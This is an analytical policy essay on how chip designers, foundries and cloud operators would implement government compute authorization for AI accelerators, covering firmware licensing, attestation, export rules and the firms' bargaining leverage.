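# Chip makers and cloud operators as implementers of AI compute authorization

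## What compute authorization is and why firms would have to carry it out

Compute authorization is a scheme in which AI chips may run, or run at scale, only with current permission from a public body. These chips, called accelerators, are processors that companies such as NVIDIA design for training and running AI, and cloud companies install them in data centers by the tens of thousands. No government or international organization operates such a scheme today. Researchers and a few legislators have proposed versions of it, some to stop a dangerous AI project or slow the whole field for a time, others to make smuggled chips useless. In each version, an authorizing body grants or withholds permission, and private firms implement the decision by building and maintaining either a check inside the chip or a check on the customers of the cloud company that owns it.

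### Why chips, and how a chip can check anything

People who want to control AI often focus on hardware, mainly because accelerators (specialized AI chips), unlike released models, can't be copied in an afternoon. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) gives the standard list of reasons, quoting a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues: compute, or processing power, is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is extremely concentrated. "Excludable" means that a seller or a state can keep a particular buyer from having it. Developers also need more and more compute to keep up. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the computing power behind the top AI models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years, so a developer without chips falls behind quickly.

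A chip can enforce a permission by using digital signatures, a standard computer security method. A signing key is a secret number that its holder uses to mark a message or program as approved. Anyone with the matching public number can check the mark but cannot use that number to forge one. If a manufacturer writes the public number into a chip at the factory, the chip can tell genuine messages from false ones.

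Firmware is the low-level software inside the chip, and it normally runs only if the maker has signed it. In attestation, the chip uses its own key to sign a short report of its identity and state on request, including details such as its serial number and the firmware version it has loaded. Whoever checks the report also needs some assurance that the key belongs to a real chip and not to a program imitating one, and that assurance usually comes from the maker.

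### Buterin's weekly signatures

The cleanest design comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who published it in *d/acc* in January 2025. Buterin would first make the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for the damage it does, and would turn to hardware only if liability is too weak. The goal would then be the ability to cut the compute available worldwide by roughly 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment, so that people have time to prepare.

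Under compute authorization, makers of industrial-scale AI hardware would put a small trusted chip into each unit. Laptops and other consumer devices would be exempt. Once a week, three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, would each sign an approval, and the chip would let the hardware keep running only if it received all three signatures. The approval would name no device, so the same signatures would work for every machine in the world. For more assurance, the chip could also require cryptographic proof that the bodies had published the signatures on a blockchain, which would stop anyone from handing them out privately.

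Because all three bodies must sign every week to keep the world's accelerators running, any one of them can shut everything down by staying silent. The bodies also cannot cut off only a smuggler or a reckless laboratory, or quietly keep one army's data center running during a shutdown. Buterin wants this restriction because he expects any safety rule that a government passes to exempt its own military by default. He thinks a shutdown by legal order would tend toward such exemptions, while a shared signature leaves no practical way to authorize one device without authorizing all of them.

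Under Buterin's proposal, chips would need signatures from three bodies to keep running. The signatures would apply to every chip alike, but the firmware determines what a chip does when they fail to arrive. A maker could therefore exempt a batch of chips by shipping it with the check switched off, without any of the three bodies signing anything. Buterin proposes random inspection, which would help, but inspectors would have to establish which code a chip is really running, and the easiest tool for that is the maker's own attestation. He specifies who signs, but not who makes the trusted chip, who holds the key to its firmware or who repairs it after someone finds a vulnerability.

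He also acknowledges that the approach is a stopgap, because he expects laptops to match today's supercomputers in about five years.

### Expiring licenses, and permission through the cloud company

The more common proposal is a license for each chip or owner, with a named holder and an end date. In Gomes's version, the chip verifies its license without a network connection, and the owner periodically renews it over a network or by physical delivery, which matters for military and industrial sites that stay offline on purpose. When the license expires, the chip slows down or shuts off. Gomes chooses the milder penalty for his own minimal set of rules, under which hardware that misses a scheduled check-in loses some capability but keeps working. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a Compute Pause Button, a set of measures meant to prevent training runs above a fixed amount of computation. It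 includes offline licensing, hard caps on the number of calculations, and identity checks on chip buyers. They say they do not assume that the political will, institutions or technology are ready.

Unlike Buterin's signatures, licenses of this kind let the authorizing body refuse one owner, favor another or charge for renewal. The body also has to keep an accurate list of chips and owners, and every entry is a decision that somebody has a reason to contest.

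In the cloud version, the chip is unchanged and the company that runs the data center must turn away customers who lack permission. The United States has had a rule of this type since November 2026. The Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US export controls, issued the interim rule to keep buyers from getting around chip restrictions by renting machines in third countries, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Overseas companies with NVIDIA hardware now need a US license before they lease significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Companies that already have such leases have 90 days, until February 2027, to obtain a license or drop the customer. Those that do neither risk fines, criminal charges or a place on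 a trade blacklist.

The amount of compute at stake is uncertain. Mint cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access supplies 24% of China's AI compute, while ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* puts the share that passes through the cloud loophole at two-fifths.

The rule is only a partial model for compute authorization because it governs who may rent a chip, and the chips still work if an operator ignores it. Its division of labor does carry over, in which a public agency decides and a private company carries out the refusals.

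| Form | Whom the permission names | Where the check happens | What happens without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly signatures | No one; one approval serves all chips | Trusted chip in each industrial-scale unit | All covered hardware stops |
| Expiring license | One chip or one owner | Inside the licensed chip | That chip slows or stops |
| Permission through the cloud operator | A customer or a lease | The operator's own customer checks | The operator must refuse; the chips still run |

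### Who designs, makes and owns accelerators

Epoch AI tracks five chip designers, NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Fabrication is more concentrated. Gomes describes the frontier supply chain as essentially NVIDIA in design and TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, in fabrication, though he gives no percentage for either. Samsung also fabricates AI chips. A former US official told ChinaTalk that one part of the November 2026 rule closes loopholes through which Chinese companies had chips made at TSMC, Samsung and elsewhere.

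The hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These figures are approximate, because Epoch converts every chip into NVIDIA H100 equivalents by peak speed and builds its totals from company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the company that rents them out, so the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear as owners. OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic relies mainly on Amazon and Google. Epoch's total for China excludes smuggled chips.

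Google holds around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of that is TPUs, which Google designs itself. The other hyperscalers rely mostly on NVIDIA chips. Google's TPUs therefore make up nearly a fifth of the world total. Even with NVIDIA's full cooperation, an authorizing body would have no check in any of those TPUs. To get one, it would have to deal with a company that designs the chips, owns them, rents them out and trains its own AI on them.

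If all five hyperscalers switched off every accelerator they own, the world would lose 71% of its compute, well short of Buterin's target of a 90% cut. Neoclouds (smaller companies that mainly rent out accelerators), Chinese firms and many others own the rest. A 90% cut is also possible only if chips that predate the mechanism make up no more than a tenth of world compute by the time the pause comes. The body would therefore need a handful of firms to build the check, and nearly everyone's machines to include it.

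### Capture, and a dependence that is not capture

A regulator is captured when it is steered toward the interests of those it regulates and away from the public's. The usual accounts describe four channels: money, jobs, access and information. The industry can make campaign gifts or fund the agency's budget. Officials may have come from the industry or hope to work there. Firms get meetings with officials, while their critics can only submit written comments. The regulator may also come to believe what the firms believe because it hears from nobody else. All four channels influence what people inside the regulator want or think is true, and the familiar remedies (gift bans, cooling-off periods, public records of meetings, experts on the payroll) target the same people.

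Suppose an authorizing body is funded by the treasury, bars its staff from ever working for a chip company, meets in public, and employs engineers who understand NVIDIA's firmware as well as NVIDIA's do. It orders that every accelerator must check for a new kind of signature starting in March. NVIDIA replies that it can deliver the change in December, or sooner if chips already sold are left out. The body's engineers may know exactly which lines of code to change, and may even be sure that March is feasible, but the chips load only firmware signed with NVIDIA's key. The body can fine NVIDIA, but it can't install the change itself. Its officials may then accept December without being corrupt or deceived, because they judge, perhaps correctly, that a working check in December serves the public better than a March rule that no chip implements.

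The claim under test is that a regulator can be free of all four channels of capture and still need the firm, and that this need can change its rules. Unlike capture, dependence doesn't change what the regulator wants, but it limits what the regulator can get. Economists call this general pattern hold-up, in which one party extracts better terms from a partner that has come to depend on it and cannot quickly leave.

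Gomes comes closest to making this claim. He warns that hardware governance depends on the cooperation of very few private actors, and he considers the participation of chip manufacturers a greater constraint than technical feasibility. But he treats this as a problem of getting started. He expects manufacturers to join because chips with built-in safeguards would open markets that export controls now close, and because one international standard is cheaper to meet than several national ones. The claim under test goes further, since on this view the scheme would still depend on the firms after they join, because firmware needs repair and keys need a custodian for as long as the scheme runs.

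Al Ramiah and colleagues, making a different point, compare enforcement of compute limits to payroll tax, which employers withhold before the worker sees the money. Tax authorities depend on employers, but this dependence gives no single employer much power, because there are millions of them and any competent bookkeeper can do the job. Chips are different because only NVIDIA can sign firmware for NVIDIA's chips.

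There are two good reasons to doubt the claim. The first is that the disagreement may only be about terminology, since a broad enough definition of capture includes anything that makes a regulator lenient toward a firm. Even under that definition, the remedies would differ, because a cooling-off period does nothing to shorten the time the body would need to get the firmware written without NVIDIA. The second reason is more serious. A firm that delays could lose export licenses and large government contracts, or be prosecuted, so a state could depend on the firm without the firm gaining anything from it. Evidence for the claim would have to come from cases in which a regulator with no sign of capture changed a rule, a date or an exemption because only the firm could do the work. Cases in which a regulator compelled the firm to act, or easily replaced it, would be evidence against the claim.

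### What exists at the end of 2026

No national or international authorizing body exists. The closest plan comes from Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who has designed chips. In May 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted regulators to write rules for tracking chips after sale and for keeping them from booting up without a proper license under export controls. The Chip Security Act, a bill now before Congress that he cosponsors, would reveal where a diverted chip is but, as Infobae points out, would not let anyone switch it off. In November 2026 Foster said that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. It would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, and the chip would have to verify that license before it could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This is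 the license form of authorization, applied in one country to stop smuggling, and so far Foster has only announced it.

The firms have begun to supply some of the tools for compute authorization. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence tool to verify which chips they have and where, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. The auditors will therefore rely on NVIDIA's own tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. NVIDIA made the announcement in the week when its chief executive was due to answer questions in Congress about how its chips had reached China, so political pressure can evidently influence the company.

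## Listing the jobs only the firms can do: building, updating and attesting

In the example above, NVIDIA could turn a March deadline into a December one because its chips load only firmware that carries its signature. Signing is one of about a dozen jobs in a compute authorization scheme, and some give a firm more leverage than others. That leverage depends on the replacement time, meaning how long the authorizing body would need to get a job done without the firm that now does it. The body could take over some jobs in weeks, on a modest budget. For others it would have to wait years for a new generation of chips, and for a few, on chips already sold, it would have no substitute for the firm.

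This section follows one accelerator from specification to scrap, under a rule that it needs a new signed approval every week, to show where that time is long. The example is an NVIDIA GPU because most published designs start from one. Nobody has publicly demonstrated an accelerator that works under such a rule, so the account combines firms' current practices for ordinary chips with researchers' proposals.

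### From drawing to silicon

Three kinds of firm handle the chip. The designer draws the circuits, writes the firmware and keeps the keys. The foundry, usually TSMC for frontier chips, sees the silicon layer by layer. The cloud operator buys the finished machine and knows which customers use it and what they run. Google is both designer and cloud operator for its TPUs, but it lacks the foundry's view of the silicon.

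An authorizing body can specify without help that a chip must stop computing if it has no valid approval from the past week. It is harder to specify which of the chip's clocks measures the week, what happens to a training run on thousands of GPUs when one of them stops, and whether "stops" means a full halt or a severe slowdown. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which a GPU with a lapsed license falls back to 1% of its performance. The body could choose between a halt and 1% on political grounds, but the cost to customers and the engineering required depend on details of the chip that NVIDIA doesn't publish.

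Checks built into a chip's circuits can be small. In one design that Ansari reviews, thousands of security blocks sit across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors and each able to switch off a piece of logic the chip needs to work. Ten thousand blocks would take up about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100, a widely used NVIDIA data-center GPU, although Ansari suspects that a properly hardened block would need more room. Placing them is harder because only the designer has the drawings, so the body would have to trust that the blocks control the logic that matters. Outsiders could supply the block, since open-source security designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already exist, but NVIDIA's engineers would still have to wire it in.

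As of 2023, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced logic chips. NVIDIA could in principle move from TSMC to Samsung or Intel, but it would first have to redo much of the physical layout for the new process. The body would rely on the foundry to make the circuit as drawn, and inspectors could check this by cutting open sample chips. TSMC can refuse to make next year's chips, but unlike NVIDIA, it can't update chips that have left the plant.

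The chip also receives its identity during manufacture. An H100 leaves the factory with secret keys fused into the GPU, and NVIDIA keeps a list of the matching public keys. Anyone who checks an attestation needs that list, or a certificate that leads back to NVIDIA. The body would be trusting that each entry stands for one physical chip and that no copy of the secret key exists anywhere else. It could post its own staff in the plant to watch future chips being made, or to install a second key in them, but it is too late to do either for chips already in the field.

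### Petrie's license

New circuits take years to develop, so *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a minimal form of offline licensing that a chip maker could deliver as a firmware update to chips people already own.

The license is a small file that lists the number of clock cycles the chip may run, the chip's identity, and a license number. The regulator signs the file with its private key. Petrie's sample license grants one chip 10^15 cycles. A GPU running continuously at 1.65 billion cycles per second would use that up in almost exactly a week, so the sample approximates a weekly authorization. Petrie counts cycles because every AI chip can do so, and because he wants only to switch chips on or off, without judging what they compute.

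When the chip starts up, or runs out of allowance, it looks in its own memory for a license and makes four checks:

1. The license names this chip.
2. The license number is higher than any the chip has used before.
3. The allowance makes sense (a negative number, for instance, does not).
4. The signature matches the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware.

If the license passes, the chip records its number, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally while the meter counts down. At zero it halts and checks for another license. If it finds none, it returns an error indicating that a license is required and does not compute. Switching the chip off erases the remaining allowance, because saving it would require secure rewritable memory that the chip may not have.

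Memory also limits how often the body can ask for renewal. The chip must keep a permanent record of the licenses it has used, and the natural place is a set of tiny fuses that it can blow but never restore. Petrie guesses that a chip has tens or hundreds of spare bits in these fuses. In the simplest arrangement, each license would use one bit, so weekly licenses would need 260 bits over five years, and a chip with fifty to spare would run out in less than a year. He suggests making each license last longer. A body that wanted weekly renewal would have to ask NVIDIA how many spare bits there are, because Petrie could not tell from the public documents.

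A second trade-off concerns how many licenses a chip stores. Petrie wants it to hold several, so that a late delivery doesn't interrupt work. But a chip with four weekly licenses in memory keeps running for a month after the body stops issuing them, which matters a great deal if the purpose is an emergency pause. The body can settle this trade-off by itself, since it decides how many licenses to issue.

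In Petrie's design, the regulator holds one secret, the private key that signs licenses, and the maker holds most of the rest. The maker signs the firmware, which contains the public key the chip uses to check every license. Each chip has its own private key for signing attestation reports, and the maker keeps the list of matching public keys. The maker can therefore override the regulator's control over licensing. If NVIDIA released firmware with a different public key, the chips that loaded it would take their licenses from a different regulator. This is a deliberate tradeoff. The maker's signature also keeps a chip's owner from changing the regulator's key, and relying on it lets the design work without new hardware.

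Buterin's shared signatures would need only small changes to the license file. If the file left out the chip's identity, one license would work on every chip, and Petrie already allows for requiring several regulators to sign together. The chip maker would still sign the firmware containing the regulators' public keys.

Petrie leaves building the design to the makers. He does not want them to decide who gets a license, because they have a conflict of interest; for example, they might want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing a customer. He also wants outside auditors and researchers to test the design, since a maker would like to build it cheaply and disturb its customers as little as possible.

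Petrie estimates that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six, and that both new and already sold chips could have the firmware within a year. A hardware version would take two to four years. He thinks the change is probably simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA put into its gaming cards in 2021, which had to tell one kind of work from another, whereas a license only has to count cycles. NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 lists the security features his design needs. But he worked from public documents, and he calls the estimate rough because the effort depends on chip details that only the maker knows. A body that used Petrie's paper to dispute NVIDIA's timeline would still depend on NVIDIA for those details.

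### What is ready and what is still research

Two years after Petrie's estimate, Ansari surveyed the published proposals and sorted 20 mechanisms into four grades. "Currently deployable" means a working prototype or production system exists. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are concepts with no clear way to build them. Where sources disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious rating.

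Most of the measures that are ready now monitor use or deny access from outside the chip. Cloud companies already suspend accounts and limit access to accelerators. For billing and fraud detection, they also collect data on chip-hours, accelerator types, power draw and network traffic, which is much of what a regulator would want to know. Classifiers trained on this kind of data have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, though only where the operator and its customers cooperated. Inspectors can visit data centers, and customs agencies can hold back exports.

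Near-term mechanisms include identity checks on cloud customers, a registry of chips, location verification by software, and attestation built on the security features in today's commercial chips. Ansari cites a separate analysis that puts the cost of location verification at under $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers.

The mechanisms that would make a chip refuse to work are all further off. Ansari grades on-chip metering, hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing as R&D. A scheme in which several parties must sign before a large training run can start is speculative and has no prototype. Buterin's weekly signatures closely resemble it. Ansari lists what the system should do when one signatory doesn't answer as an open question. In Buterin's scheme, a missing signature is meant to stop the chips, but engineers would still have to tell a deliberate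 refusal from a broken server.

Petrie's "within a year" and Ansari's "requires R&D" conflict less than they seem to, because they assess different things. Petrie estimated the labor for a minimal firmware version that he admits would not be fully secure, while Ansari graded what anyone had publicly shown to work, with treaties between rival states in mind. The difference matters most for timing. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip metering, and that sufficiently wide deployment would take another four years. If the firms had started when the survey appeared in April 2026, they would finish between late 2031 and spring 2034. Ansari also warns that advanced chipmaking may be less concentrated by then, which would leave fewer firms that a government could simply instruct.

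A survey of publications can't record what a firm has in its laboratory. By December 2025, NVIDIA had been privately demonstrating location software for some months, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). An "R&D" rating therefore means that no outsider has seen the technology work. An authorizing body would start with the same gap in its knowledge and would have to ask the firms how far their work had progressed.

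### Registering the buyer and delivering the approval

If licenses name an owner, the body needs to know who has each chip once it is for sale. NVIDIA often doesn't deal with that owner directly. Manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro build its chips into servers, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, and resellers find many of the customers. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes an executive at one reseller, International Computer Concepts of Illinois, who says its honest customers in Malaysia have already passed screening and background checks. The buyers' names are therefore spread over many firms, each of which vouches for its own customers. NVIDIA can still stop shipments. After the November 2026 rule appeared, it told its manufacturing partners not to ship servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and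 Indonesia.

A public body could keep the register itself. Ansari compares a chip registry to nuclear material accounting, with a unique identifier that follows each chip from fabrication to destruction, and considers it feasible in the near term because so few plants make advanced chips. Makers would have to report every serial number, and owners would have to report every resale. The registry's weakness is that someone has to physically count the machines. Authorities in the United States and Singapore have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, for more than a year over suspected diversion of chips, which it denies. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has defended his company's dealings with Megaspeed by saying that NVIDIA studied all of its deployments and "counted every one", as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports. Unless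 the investigators have done their own count, they have to rely on NVIDIA's.

When an operator rents the chip out, the register of owners no longer shows who uses it. Only the operator knows that, and under the November 2026 rule the operator must prove to the Commerce Department that its end users include no restricted parties. Neither NVIDIA nor another cloud company can supply that proof.

Delivering the weekly approval is the easiest job to delegate. The signature protects the contents, so the body needs the carrier only to deliver on time. Petrie suggests using the makers' existing servers, to spare the regulator the cost of running its own. For sites kept off the network, he would have owners send in a list of their chips by email or through a web page. A sensible body would probably use several routes at once, because a chip can't distinguish a refused approval from one held up in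 delivery.

### Attestation, as Fleet Intelligence does it

Approvals set what a chip may do, and attestation reports to the body whether the chip is staying within those limits. Attestation is the part of the scheme that already exists as a product. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence began as a way for data-center operators to monitor their machines. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server and enrolls the server with NVIDIA. Within a few minutes, the server appears on a dashboard that NVIDIA hosts.

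Two streams of information then leave the server. One is telemetry, a running record of temperature, power use, workload and errors, which the service keeps for 365 days by default. The other is for the integrity check. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration, and the GPU signs them with certificates that trace back to NVIDIA's root of trust, the original key from which all the others derive their authority. Another NVIDIA service compares the signed measurements with reference values that NVIDIA produces when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. NVIDIA says these checks run daily or on demand.

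It is the integrity measurements that carry the chip's signature. NVIDIA makes no such claim for the telemetry, so an auditor shouldn't read a graph of GPU usage as if the chip itself had vouched for it. Location needs the same care. In December 2025 an NVIDIA official told Reuters that the software would estimate a chip's position from the time its messages take to reach NVIDIA's servers, about as precisely as other internet services can. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* also has "compute zones", groups of machines in one data center, state or country, and there the operator assigns each machine to its zone by hand. A report that a chip is in Malaysia could rest on a measurement or on a label that the customer chose, and BIS auditors would need to know which. (Whether chips could verify their location at all was in dispute before the software appeared, a quarrel that belongs with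 the writing of technical rules.)

NVIDIA issues the identity, writes the reference values, performs the comparison and runs the dashboard. It has published the agent's source code, so outsiders can see what data leaves a customer's server. The comparison is the easiest of these jobs to hand to another organization. Intel runs an attestation service that also covers two NVIDIA GPUs, the H100 and the newer B200, which suggests that a public body could run a checker too, perhaps within months. Whoever took over would still need to know what genuine firmware looks like, and that information originates with the firm that builds it. NVIDIA's checking service also issues a signed token with each result. An auditor who received the token could confirm that the result came from NVIDIA, which is better evidence than a spreadsheet the customer downloaded from the dashboard.

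Whoever runs the check also learns about the GPUs being checked. NVIDIA collects the IP address and unique identity of each GPU its service examines, and says it deletes the data once it no longer needs them. If a public body ran the check instead, it would receive the same information about data centers all over the world, and some governments might prefer to leave the check with a company.

Fleet Intelligence does the reporting that compute authorization requires, but it can't enforce a refusal by stopping a chip. NVIDIA says that the agent only reads data, that NVIDIA GPUs have no kill switch, and that no one, including the company, can disable them remotely.

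NVIDIA's software also became compulsory in stages. When the company announced it in December 2025, it was still in development and installing it was to be optional. General release came in May 2026. In November, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to enroll to become official NVIDIA partners, which get preferred access to scarce chips. On November 30, NVIDIA extended the requirement to neoclouds outside the United States. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) noted that the announcement omitted the starting date, the chip generations covered and the consequences of refusing. Because the requirement is part of NVIDIA's own terms, NVIDIA can change it.

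NVIDIA doesn't publish how many of its chips are in use, so the tool's 100,000 or more GPUs can only be roughly estimated as a share of the installed base (the accelerators already running). For comparison, NVIDIA operates hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own DGX Cloud service. It also booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, according to CNA. Assuming about $50,000 of revenue per GPU, including the networking gear sold with it, that would be about two million GPUs, and 100,000 would be 5% of them. This estimate gives only the order of magnitude, since not all of that revenue comes from data-center GPUs. The true share is probably lower, because the installed base also includes GPUs sold in other years and through other subsidiaries.

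Some of the 100,000 may not sign anything, either, because the integrity check works only on NVIDIA's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Hopper chips, including the H100, can join the inventory but can't take part in the check. If the November requirement covers Hopper, a neocloud full of H100s could meet it as written and still give BIS no signed evidence from the chips themselves.

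### Patches, new keys, repairs and scrap

Someone will eventually find a flaw in the firmware. Outside researchers may find it, and Petrie proposes that chip makers pay them for this, but NVIDIA has to write and sign the fix, and each owner then has to install it. Attestation can show the authorizing body which version a chip is running. For chips already sold, Petrie proposes that governments order the update where the law allows, and otherwise make it a condition of easy approval for future purchases, or of the warranty. The warranty condition is useful because owners care about their warranties, but only the maker can impose it. The maker would have to keep supporting its chips for as long as they last, even if it had no commercial reason to support a six-year-old model.

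Chips under Petrie's design would also need new firmware from NVIDIA, containing a new public key, if the body's own signing key leaked or a new institution took over the job. One design that Ansari reviews, which uses thousands of security blocks, fixes the public key permanently in the circuit. Neither NVIDIA nor the regulator could change that key, so the regulator would have to keep the matching private key secret for as long as the chip was in use. The key that gives each chip its identity is fused in at the factory and can be replaced only by replacing the chip.

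When licenses name individual chips, an operator who replaces a failed GPU needs a new license before the machine can go back to work, because the new chip has a different identity and the old license doesn't cover it. GPUs fail often in large clusters. Operators, server makers and independent workshops can all do the physical repair, and the authorizing body mostly has to trust them about where the failed parts went.

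The data center's owner also owns the chip and decides whether to scrap or sell it at the end of its life. Named licenses make this stage simple, because the body can stop issuing them and the chip will stop working wherever it ends up. With Buterin's shared signatures, a second-hand chip runs like any other, so the body would need a witness to the chip's destruction to be sure it was no longer in use.

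For several of these jobs, who else could do them depends on whether the chip has already been made, so the table's last column separates existing chips from future ones where that matters. The column leaves out a separate enforcement processor with keys shared by several governments, which belongs with the ways to make the body less dependent on the firms.

| Job | Who does it today | What the authorizing body takes on trust | Who else could do it |
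|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The designer | That the technical limits it reports are real | The body can write the rule; outside engineers can fill in part of the detail |
| Circuit design | The designer | That the check governs the logic that matters | Others can supply a security block; only the designer can wire it in |
| Fabrication | Mainly TSMC | That the silicon matches the drawings | Samsung or Intel, after a new layout |
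| Installing the secret key | The maker, during manufacture | That each key belongs to one chip and has no copies | Chips already made: no one. Future chips: the body's staff in the plant |
| Signing firmware | The designer | That the signed code does what the rule requires | Chips already made: no one without the designer's key. Future chips: a second signer alongside it |
| Registering the buyer | Server makers, resellers and cloud operators, each for its own customers | Names, counts and resales | The body, if makers report serial numbers and owners report resales |
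| Delivering approvals | No one yet | Arrival on time | Almost anyone |
| Checking attestations | NVIDIA; Intel for some NVIDIA GPUs | That the reference values are right | The body or another firm, with reference values from the designer |
| Patching | The designer writes and signs; the operator installs | That the fix works and that operators have installed it | Outsiders can find flaws and test fixes, but can't sign them |
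| Replacing keys | The designer, through firmware | That the new public key is the body's own | Keys in firmware: no one else. Keys fused into the chip: no one at all |
| Repair | Operators, server makers and the designer | That failed parts are out of use | Any competent workshop |
| Retirement | The owner | That the chip is scrap | An independent recycler; with named licenses, the body itself, by not renewing |

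## Estimating how much bargaining power the firms have

For several jobs on that list, the authorizing body has no substitute for the chip's designer, but this gives the designer bargaining power only if it can withstand the consequences of refusing. If a government could stop NVIDIA's sales on the day NVIDIA missed a deadline, and keep them stopped until the work was ready, the firm would gain little from being the only one able to sign its own firmware. Its bargaining power depends on how much a refusal would harm the body and NVIDIA, and how long each could withstand that harm.

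### Hold-up

Economists studied this kind of dependence in the 1970s to explain why firms so often buy their suppliers instead of signing contracts with them. Oliver Williamson wrote in 1975 of "ex post small numbers opportunism". Many firms may compete for a contract, but once the winner and the customer have invested in working together, neither has many alternatives, and either can exploit the other. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) uses the example of a printing press to explain the problem.

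The owner of the press leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day, which just covers $1,500 in operating costs and $4,000 toward paying off the machine. Another publisher in the area would pay at most $3,500. Before installing the press, the owner could have turned down anything below $5,500. Once it is installed, the publisher can claim to be short of money and offer slightly more than $3,500, and the owner earns more by accepting than by switching customers. The publisher can therefore take up to $2,000 a day from the owner, the difference between the original price and the other publisher's best offer.

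The owner can also exploit the publisher, which is the case that matters for chips. A newspaper with no other press nearby loses a great deal from even a short stoppage. The owner can ask for more money by claiming breakdowns or high maintenance costs, and the publisher would have trouble proving in court that the claims were false. Klein and colleagues add that an open threat to break the contract and remove the press is "credible even though illegal", because the newspaper is harmed long before a court rules.

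Under compute authorization, the authorizing body would depend on NVIDIA to implement its checks. If the body wants the checks in place by March and NVIDIA offers December, NVIDIA may need the extra months for testing, because a bug could halt thousands of GPUs in the middle of a training run. If it doesn't need them, the body can sue and may win, but the chips would run unchecked until the case ended. A legal duty to cooperate therefore reduces the firm's leverage without removing it.

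Hold-up also differs from monopoly. Klein and colleagues point out that it can arise in a market with many suppliers, because the dependence comes from the investment, not from a shortage of sellers. More competition among chip designers would give buyers better prices and more choice, but an AMD chip already in a data center would still load only firmware that AMD had signed. A body that wanted to control that chip would need AMD's cooperation, however small AMD's market share.

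A customer can protect itself from a supplier by owning the production equipment, writing a long and detailed contract, or making clear that bad behavior will lose the supplier future business. Newspapers mostly own their presses, while book publishers mostly don't, because a book can wait and can be printed anywhere in the country. An authorization scheme with weekly approvals would be as time-sensitive as a newspaper, but no government is likely to buy NVIDIA, and enforcing a contract would depend on the same slow courts. The remaining option is to threaten the supplier's future business, which a government, unlike an ordinary customer, can do by banning sales.

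### Splitting the difference

A simple bargaining model puts the two threats on one scale. Call the body's loss if the talks fail *B*, and the firm's loss *F*. In a deal, the firm does the work and receives a concession worth *x*, such as a later start date, an exemption or an easier test. Assume that the concession costs the body exactly what it is worth to the firm. Compared with no deal, the body is then better off by *B* − *x* and the firm by *x* + *F*. If the two are equally patient and equally skilled, they split the total gain evenly:

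*B* − *x* = *x* + *F*, so *x* = (*B* − *F*)/2

These invented numbers show how the formula behaves. The body loses 10 units each month without a working check and would need 36 months to replace the firm, so *B* is 360. The firm loses 30 units each month of a sales ban, but the ban is politically sustainable for only 2 months, so *F* is 60. The firm's concession is (360 − 60)/2 = 150. If the body could replace the firm in 6 months, *B* would also be 60 and the concession would be zero.

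| Case (invented units) | Replacement time | Length of ban | Body's loss, *B* | Firm's loss, *F* | Concession to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 36 months | 2 months | 360 | 60 | 150 |
| Quick replacement | 6 months | 2 months | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Long ban | 36 months | 12 months | 360 | 360 | 0 |
| No ban available | 36 months | none | 360 | 0 | 180 |
| Chips already sold, five years of use left | 60 months | 2 months | 600 | 60 | 270 |

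In these units, each extra month of replacement time adds 5 to the concession, and each extra month of ban subtracts 15. The firm loses far more per month than the body but still comes out ahead in the starting example, because the body's losses last for years, eighteen times as long as the firm's.

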